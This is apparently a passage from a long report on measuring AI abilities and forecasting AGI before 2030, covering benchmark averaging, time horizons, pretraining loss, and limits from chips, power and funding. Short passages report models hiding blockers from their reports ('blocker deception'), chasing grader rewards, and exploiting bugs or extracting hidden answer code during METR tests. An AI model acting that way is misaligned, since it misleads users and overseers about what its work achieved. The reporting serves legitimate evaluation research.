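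People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looked for the same pattern in language models, using four benchmarks. One factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group contained only four models, so the finding of a decline is provisional.

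AI's abilities could be uneven even if there were a very strong general factor. Suppose each new model were better than the last at both mathematics and history, but none could store memories. Scores in the two subjects would rise together perfectly, while every model would still have the same gap in memory.

### Whether strengths can make up for a gap

A total score requires a decision about how much a strength in one domain can offset a weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. There are three common ways to average its scores:

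- Arithmetic mean: (9 × 100 + 10) / 10 = 91
- Geometric mean: (100⁹ × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 79
- Harmonic mean: 10 / (9/100 + 1/10) ≈ 53

The arithmetic mean adds the scores, so a loss of 90 points in one domain lowers the result by only nine points. The geometric mean multiplies them, so cutting any one score to a tenth reduces the result by about a fifth. The harmonic mean uses reciprocals, and the reciprocal of 10 is larger than the reciprocals of the nine perfect scores combined. If the tenth score were zero, the arithmetic mean would still be 90, but the other two would be zero.

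Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets excellence in some abilities hide the complete absence of another. The proposed alternative uses a family of averages:

M(p) = (average of sᵖ over all domains)^(1/p)

Here s is the score in a domain, and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati averages M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1. The system in the example gets about 77, GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24, and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7. The 58 comes from an earlier version of the scores.

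A measure like this is very sensitive to the lowest score. Fourati simulated a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30 for storing memories and was otherwise the same. That change would raise the arithmetic mean by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. The 16 is itself partly an artefact. GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero, so Fourati replaces that score with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with a number a hundred times smaller would have given a geometric mean of about 10.

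The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. Fourati considers a score of 24 too generous, because each domain score is an arithmetic mean. With a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%, because the model scored zero for adapting to unstated rules. But people have gaps too. A deaf mathematician would score close to zero for auditory processing, and therefore have a geometric mean near zero, but nobody would conclude that the mathematician lacked general intelligence.

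Fourati's external evidence is not strong either. GPT-5's average ability score of 24 is close to the 10–18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. This may be a coincidence, since the ARC-AGI-2 score measures something different, the percentage of puzzles solved.

How much a gap in ability matters depends on how the work combines abilities. A deaf mathematician can work in writing and use an interpreter, so other abilities and a little help largely make up for the lack of hearing. Memory loss is harder to work around. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, kept a normal IQ but needed care for the rest of his life.

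Developers already use an AI system's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses, and Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". A model that cannot store what it learns can reread the relevant documents each time, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. The researchers argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. If so, a large working memory can substitute for long-term memory in an afternoon of programming, but not in a year of managing a department. A single average score does not show this difference, which is a good reason to publish the score for each ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

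### What models could do in late 2026

The clearest strengths are in problems whose answers can be checked. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions in passing that Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof is reportedly in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If so, the best AI is well beyond an ordinary professional at this kind of work, since mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years.

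Medicine provides a direct comparison with people. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* in October, in which generalist physicians and its system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. The gap was smaller on more typical emergency cases, at 80% against 47%. The hard cases favour a system with very broad knowledge, since a generalist would normally send such patients to specialists. Simulated patients also need no physical examination.

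A third example is breaking into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

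GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But no security team was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off its safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

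The same model is much less dependable at recognising what it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy. But when Astra doesn't know an answer, it guesses 59% of the time instead of admitting ignorance. If it knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions, it would answer about 24 of the rest wrongly and admit ignorance on about 16. A user would then have about 84 confident answers, with no indication of which were wrong.

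This weakness varies greatly between models. In the same firm's tests in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Frequent guessing is therefore avoidable in language models, and a developer may be able to fix it well before 2030.

Models also don't always report what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, reduce it substantially. This matters to employers because a finished report looks the same whether the model found the missing sales figures or carried on without them.

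Another complaint is that the model, though it solves extremely hard problems, struggles to work out what the user meant it to do and tends to produce whatever an automated grader would reward (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This is one commentator's assessment, though users' feedback was also mostly negative.

AI models are also unreliable in a more ordinary way when they work with long documents. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes GDP.pdf, a test of professional work on 100 documents with 4,592 pages in total. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion for it. GPT-6 Astra had the best result in September 2026, passing 33.2% of the tasks. A model can meet most of the criteria and still score this low. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass only about a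 third of the tasks, if its errors were independent. Such a model might be good enough for a reader who needed a broadly correct summary, but a lawyer who needed every exclusion in a contract would still have to check the whole contract.

Sensory abilities are also uneven. GPT-6.2 accepts text and images but not audio or video, and produces only text, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). The model alone could not score any points for hearing on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, although a product that combined it with a speech model could. However, GPT-6.2 leads Artificial Analysis' early robotics test, in which the best models can now do most of the basic tasks.

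Storing memories and learning on the job remain the most important gaps. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a test in November that shows how current systems work around these gaps. A language model controls a simulated humanoid robot and practises each household or industrial task five times. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote during practice, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

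An AI system can record a great deal in notes, such as the force needed to open a certain drawer, but practice does not change the model itself the way it changes a person. A new employee gradually learns which colleague's estimates are always too optimistic, perhaps without ever putting it into words. A system that relies on notes has to write that lesson down, find it at the right moment and apply it correctly.

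A larger working memory only postpones the problem. GPT-6.2 can take in 922,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, or about 690,000 words. If an employee reads, hears, speaks and thinks a total of 200 words a minute, a 160-hour working month comes to 1.9 million words. A system with a comparable workload would have to discard or condense almost two thirds of that without knowing which details would matter later.

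### What no human worker has

An AI system also has traits that no test of human abilities covers, because no person has them.

A company can run many identical copies of a model. If a job divides into 500 separate parts, 500 copies can do them simultaneously, and the company needs no time to recruit or train them. But identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, so they add less as independent checkers than as extra labour. If two people check a document independently and each misses one error in ten, both will miss the same error only about one time in a hundred. When one copy of a model misses an error, a second copy with the same blind spot may miss it nearly every time.

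Copies can also share what they learn. When a developer improves a model, every copy can have the new skill the same day, whereas a hospital that wants 1,000 nurses to learn a new procedure has to train each of them. A bad update likewise affects all the copies.

Models also work quickly and continuously. At an ordinary speed of 50 tokens a second, a model produces about 2,250 words a minute, roughly 15 times the speed of speech. A system that never stops works 168 hours a week, more than four times as many as someone with a 40-hour week.

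Finally, an employer can pay for AI systems by the task, choosing between them for each one and paying nothing when there is no work. 凤凰网 reports that the average task in Artificial Analysis' main index costs about $4 with GPT-6.2 Astra, $1.01 with the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol and $26.54 with Claude Fable 5.2.

Running a model can be a small part of the cost of using it, though. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $4, a person spends 15 minutes checking it at $60 an hour, and one attempt in three is good enough. Each success then takes three attempts and three checks, which cost $57, including $45 for the checking. Making the model free would save $12 per success, while making it succeed every time would save $38.

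### Steinhardt's sketch of a 2030 model

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt described most of these traits in a 2023 essay, *What will GPT-2030 look like?* Steinhardt extrapolated from trends in computing, data and algorithms to the kind of large language model that a leading company might have in 2030. The main predictions were:

- It would be superhuman at some tasks, including coding, hacking and mathematics.
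- It would work about five times as fast as a person, measured in words.
- Its developer could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work in about 2.4 months.
- The copies would pool what they learned, and so gain the equivalent of 2,500 years of human learning in a day.
- It would be trained on unusual kinds of data, possibly including molecular structures and network traffic.

The prediction about mathematics has already come true, four years before the target date. The one about hacking is close to coming true, although the British test had no human team for comparison and nobody defending the network. The evidence on coding is more mixed, since Artificial Analysis found no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in its index of coding agents. The predicted speed now looks low for producing text, but a model can lose much of its speed advantage when it spends hours on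 trial and error. The predicted number of copies is hard to check because companies seldom disclose how much computing power they could devote to one model.

The prediction about shared learning is the furthest from coming true. Copies of a model have the same abilities, but they do not merge each day's experience into a common memory. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and its successor in mid-November, so users waited more than two months for an improved model. GPT-6.2 also accepts fewer kinds of data than Steinhardt expected, though specialised systems can handle some of the others.

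Steinhardt's predictions were therefore most accurate for abilities that developers can train with checkable answers, and least accurate so far for learning from experience. If that pattern continues, a 2030 model's strongest abilities will be a poor guide to whether it can hold a job.

### A month's work, compared

Suppose a hospital group wants to know why its waiting times have risen, and gives the same month-long project to an experienced analyst and a hypothetical human-equivalent AI system. The system can do every part of the project at least as well as the analyst, including the parts that depend on memory and on judging what people want. The hours below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

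| Part of the project | Analyst | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Read 4,000 pages of records | 40 hours | 1 hour |
| Write and run the analysis | 50 hours | 2 hours |
| Interview 20 members of staff | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Discuss progress and changes of plan with managers | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Write the report | 20 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Total | 160 hours | 53.5 hours |

The system is dozens of times faster at three of the project's five parts, but finishes the whole project only three times as fast. Interviews and meetings go only as fast as the people in them, most of whom are not available in the evening. Even if everything else took no time, the system would still need 50 hours. If 20 copies of the system each interview one person at the same time, the interviews take an hour and a half, and the total falls to 25 hours.

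The work may also differ in quality. The analyst has to skim most of the 4,000 pages, while the system can read all of them. At the token prices that Artificial Analysis lists for GPT-6.2 Astra, reading them all once would cost about $21, assuming 500 words to a page. The system could test many explanations for the delays, while the analyst has time for only a few.

The system and the analyst are most evenly matched at interviewing staff and dealing with managers. Developers probably had to improve the system most at those tasks before it could do the whole job. It was far better than the analyst at reading and programming long before that, and those abilities did not get worse while its weaker ones caught up. A system that equals people at its weakest tasks will therefore exceed them at most others. Unless its developers deliberately limit it, the first AI to match people at everything will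 probably be more capable than they are overall.

A system can also outperform an equally skilled person when answers are easy to check. Suppose the analyst and the system each have a 50% chance of writing a correct program on the first attempt. The system can make ten attempts in a few minutes and keep one that passes the tests. If the attempts were independent, at least one would be correct 99.9% of the time.

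Real attempts at a task are not independent. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks and always failed at another third. If the system did the same, ten attempts would raise its success rate from 50% to about 67%, because repetition would help only with the remaining third. Repetition is also of little use when no quick test can show which attempt is right, as with ten recommendations on whether to close a clinic.

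The models of late 2026 could do much of the reading, analysis and writing in this project. They would be more likely to fail in the third week, when a manager mentions that the clinic changed its booking system in March. The model would then have to remember an interview from the first week and realise that half its figures are no longer comparable. It might also fail to mention in the final report that a data file was missing.

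If the human-equivalent system succeeds, the difference between it and the analyst grows after the project ends. The analyst now knows one hospital group very well and can start on the next project there, while copies of the system can start work at 40 other hospital groups the next morning. Each copy will have everything the system learned in the first month, including any mistaken conclusion about why patients were waiting.

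## The case for AGI before 2030 from continuing trends

The simplest case for AGI before 2030 rests on current trends continuing. AI has improved quickly for several years, largely because developers have scaled up a few methods, and those methods still work. If they keep working for three more years, AI could match people across most mental work by the end of 2029, even without a scientific breakthrough or AI that improves itself.

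Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made this case in March 2025. His core claim was that four drivers of progress would all continue through 2028. When he reviewed the case 18 months later in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he wrote that they had so far. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026, he estimated that simply continuing current trends would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, which means 2029 or 2030.

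Google DeepMind's safety researchers are more guarded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes timelines as highly uncertain but finds it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. The paper is about systems at the Virtuoso level of the DeepMind grid, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which is a high standard. But "plausible" does not specify how likely this is, and people who work on safety have a reason to prepare for early dates even if they think later ones are more likely.

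### The four drivers

Todd's four drivers are:

- **Pretraining.** A developer trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts many problems, usually ones whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely.
- **More computation at answer time.** The model reasons at length, or makes several attempts, before it gives an answer.
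- **Agent software.** A program around the model gives it tools, runs it in a loop and stores its notes, so that it can work on one task for hours.

The drivers build on one another. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply what it knows. A model might learn accounting rules in pretraining and learn to check its totals through reinforcement learning. With an hour of computation and a program that opens spreadsheets, it could then audit a real ledger.

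Having four drivers makes the forecast more robust, because a developer who gets less progress from one can put more effort into another. But all four use computing power, and agents that run for hours use a great deal of it, so a shortage of chips would slow them all.

### Progress since 2024

Progress on the main measures of AI capability has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

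Epoch AI also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with other models. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Reasoning is the obvious explanation for the speed-up in the ECI trend, although the estimated date of the speed-up is five months before those models came out. Either that date is imprecise or something else contributed.

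Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, 36 points more than GPT-4 scored in March 2023. At 14 points a year, the best score would reach about 212 by the end of 2029, a gain of about 50 points in three and a half years. At 6 points a year, it would reach about 184, a gain of about 22. If a point means roughly the same all along the scale, the faster trend implies a bigger improvement than the one from GPT-4 to Fable 5, and the slower trend implies a little over half as much improvement as that.

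Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more strictly. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the earlier results only, checked how well it predicted results over the following six months, then added another result and repeated the test.

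Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted these measures best, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well, so the data can't show whether progress is now fast and steady or still accelerating. Those two possibilities imply very different levels of capability by 2029.

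The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch might also have missed an acceleration because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Their agreement would be stronger evidence of a general speed-up, and a better basis for extrapolating to AGI, if one of them covered, say, management or legal advice.

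Time horizons show a similar trend. Kwa and colleagues calculated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. According to Newsroom America, a later METR chart showed it doubling about every four months, or growing about eightfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months and says GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

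METR has had growing trouble measuring this trend. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the four-month rate. In June, METR (2026) found that the horizon it measured for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether it counted runs with cheating as failures, as successes or not at all. The model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

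### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI released rare data on the first of the four drivers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist published a measure called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, for its models since GPT-3.5. It shows how well a model predicts text that was kept out of its training, in this case from OpenAI's own code:

loss = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

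Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a rapid succession of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

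Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computing power. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 in about five or six months at the recent rate, compared with 2.7 to 3.6 years at the earlier rate.

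Nobody knows what a model in that range could do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The figures for mathematics became meaningful only after a model had produced the results.

One of the four drivers, pretraining, seems to have nearly stalled for a time. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3. The slowdown is encouraging for a forecast in one way, because AI kept advancing despite it. However, similar scores could hide gains in efficiency if the later models needed less computing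 to reach them. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training computation, which would show whether the later models needed less.

The evidence for the acceleration itself is limited, since it covers one company and less than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and an uncorrected comparison would make the decline before 2026 look too slow and the change in 2026 too sharp. That would not explain the rapid fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

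### Extrapolating to a month and a year of work

Time horizons allow a simple calculation of where these trends lead. In May 2026, the best 80% horizon on METR's software tasks was 3 hours and 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year about 2,000. The number of doublings needed is:

- For a month: log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.8
- For a year: log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the dates.

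| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 4 months until the end of 2026, then 7 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | Late 2031 |

In every row, AI can do month-long software tasks with 80% reliability before 2030. It can do year-long tasks by then only if the fast trend lasts.

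The starting level matters less than the speed of growth. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would take five to eight months. The choice of success rate matters more than this error. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, a month of work was only about two doublings away in September 2026. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach even year-long tasks in December 2029, though the AI would fail at half of them.

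The table's faster doubling times come from the 50% trend. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar, but they may have diverged. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, a ratio of 14, whereas Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six. If new models can do much longer tasks without a matching gain in reliability, the 80% horizon will take longer to double.

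At the end of 2026, the 80% horizon would be about 12 hours at the four-month rate and a little under seven at the seven-month rate, so measuring it then will give an early check on which rate holds. Todd had forecast six hours, with a range of five to nine, and in October considered that on track. If Todd is right, the 80% horizon has been following the slower trend since May, which favours the bottom row of the table.

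The calculation also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian give some support for this, finding that, for tasks longer than 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises almost steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. But nobody had measured the difficulty of a year-long task.

Some forecasters think the later doublings will be easier, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader of Todd's essay replied that people do not develop this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a multi-week feature with little supervision cannot yet plan and guide a project of a million lines. Both seem right about part of the work. Longer programming tasks do repeat the cycle of writing, testing and fixing, but they also involve decisions whose consequences appear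 only months later, and a system gets few chances to learn from those.

### Why no time horizon equals AGI

Even a one-year horizon would not show that AI could replace someone for a year. METR defines a long task as a single piece of work that people can't easily split up, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems count as 1,000 short tasks. A job contains many long and short tasks, along with interruptions and changes of plan.

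Failures also accumulate. Suppose a year's work consists of 12 month-long tasks, each depending on the one before. An AI with an 80% chance of completing each task would complete all 12 without help about 7% of the time. The same AI might be very useful if a manager caught every failure and ordered another attempt.

The software trend is also a poor guide to when AI will reach the same level in other fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. Horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, AI would be able to do month-long tasks of this kind 21 to 27 months after month-long software tasks, in the first half of 2030.

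Test results may not carry over to jobs, even within software and research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the charts imply. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of the ECI did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

Whether the extrapolation points to AGI before 2030 therefore depends on the definition. If trends continue, a system that reliably does month-long software tasks is quite likely before 2030, and it might well be an Automated Coder. To meet the much broader LEAP definition by 2030, AI would also have to improve rapidly in fields that the best-known trends barely cover.

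### Chips, power, money and data

The most common objection is that developers will run short of what they need to keep the trends going. For example, if reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it 50-fold by raising its share to half, but after that it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining by the time of Grok 4, a 2025 model. If so, the recent acceleration would be a one-time gain that moved the older trend forward by less than a year.

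This is a good reason to take the seven-month rate seriously. The expected slowdown had not appeared in the published 50% trend by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months. But developers may have postponed the slowdown by increasing their total computing fast enough, and they can't do that indefinitely.

Chip supply is already growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over three years, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about 16-fold at the current rate, compared with about 216-fold at the 2023 rate.

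Yet the measures of capability accelerated while growth in chip supply slowed. Developers got more from each chip, partly by training models to reason. Better algorithms could also get more from each chip. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation, for around $0.5 million. The result is self-reported, and the largest developers may already use similar methods. Even so, a 50-fold saving would equal more than four years of growth in chip sales at the current rate.

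Electricity is harder to add quickly. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or roughly 375 terawatt-hours a year, which is equivalent to 43 gigawatts running continuously. The agency also points to delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment.

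As a rough calculation, suppose AI used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025. Adding 375 by 2030 would let its consumption grow by about 37% a year. For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each unit of electricity would have to support 1.8 times as much computation as the year before. Todd puts the historical fall in the price of computing at about 30% a year, which is a gain of 1.4 times per dollar. If energy efficiency improves at a similar rate, electricity would limit growth in computing power to about twofold a year. That slowdown might have only a modest effect before 2030.

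Funding could run out sooner, because investors can change their minds in a week. Chip stocks in the PHLX index lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed an especially bad day for tech stocks in November to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres.

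The nervousness comes from the gap between investment and revenue. Investing $4 trillion in data centres over four or five years means spending between $800 billion and $1 trillion a year. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July 2026. Not all data centres serve AI, and other companies also earn money from it, but the gap is still very wide.

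Revenue is growing fast enough that the gap could close. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Tenfold growth would take two years at the first rate and a year and a half at the second. The price of renting chips also rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, after falling for years, which suggests that customers wanted more computing than they could get. A loss of confidence in late 2026 would probably affect the computing available in 2028 and 2029 more than in 2027, because data centres already under construction would not be cancelled when share prices fell. The Slower rows of the table depend most on 2028 and 2029.

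Training data is the remaining input. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The early end of that range has arrived, but a shortage of text has evidently not stopped progress at OpenAI yet, since its pretraining loss is falling faster than before. Reinforcement learning also needs less human text, because a model can generate its own attempts at a problem and a computer can mark them. That works much better for code than for negotiation or medical judgement, where good examples are scarce and nobody can mark an attempt quickly. A data shortage would therefore make AI's abilities more uneven, and would delay AGI most under the broad definitions.

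Together, these limits make the trend more likely to slow towards 2029, but they aren't a strong reason to expect it to stop. Accepting them means giving more weight to the lower rows of the table, which still include month-long software tasks before 2030.

### A deliberate slowdown

The trends could also break because people decide to slow them. This could happen even with plenty of chips, power and money, so a forecast should account for it separately.

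The leaders of AI companies discussed the idea openly in 2026. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly as a basis for "future pacing efforts", and cited an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the need to pace the frontier. Sam Altman, in comments Mowshowitz quotes, hoped the field could agree on common limits and noted that companies had already promised, under an accord at the White House, to establish standards and best practices for safety. That promise does not commit any of them to train less powerful models.

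A limit on pretraining loss would be simple to state. Companies might agree not to train a model below 0.70 until they had met certain safety conditions. Unlike a limit on training computation, it would still apply if a developer learned to train the same model with a fraction of the chips. But Mowshowitz points out that scores are hard to compare between companies, which use different data and divide text differently, and that the measure leaves out everything after pretraining. OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their loss hardly changed, so a limit on loss alone could leave much of the progress towards AGI unrestricted.

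A slowdown could matter even without a complete pause. Suppose the 80% horizon doubled every four months until the end of 2026 and every eight months after that. Month-long tasks would arrive in mid-2029 instead of April 2028, and year-long tasks in late 2031 instead of mid-2029. If only one company slowed down, the delay would be much shorter, since its rivals could continue at the old speed and reach each level soon after that company would have.

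Forecasters can't estimate the chance of such an agreement from a capability chart. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance of AGI before 2030 if no one intervenes, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, should give an overall figure of 40%.

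## The case for 2027 or 2028 from AI speeding up AI research

AI already does part of AI research, and each better model can do more of it, so the research may speed up. Extrapolating the trends doesn't account for this possible speedup. Forecasters who give it a lot of weight think AI could outperform top experts as early as 2027 or 2028.

### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

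1. A more capable AI supplies more research labour, for example by writing code and running experiments.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments.
3. More effort produces a more capable AI, and the loop starts again.

In a test relevant to the first stage, Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported. The gains on a real training run would presumably be much smaller, because engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code they use every day.

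AI can speed up AI research without causing runaway acceleration. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and its pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate. The next two years' worth takes one year, the following two six months, and the two after that three months. However many steps follow, the total time stays under two years. But if each doubling needs four times as much progress as the one before, the steps take one year, two years and four years, and the acceleration fades.

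Davidson therefore separates two claims. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, which Davidson calls an intelligence explosion. AGI before 2030 may require only the first to be true, since fully automated research would be much faster than today's even if its pace then levelled off.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

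In August 2026, METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, began eleven weeks of work at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

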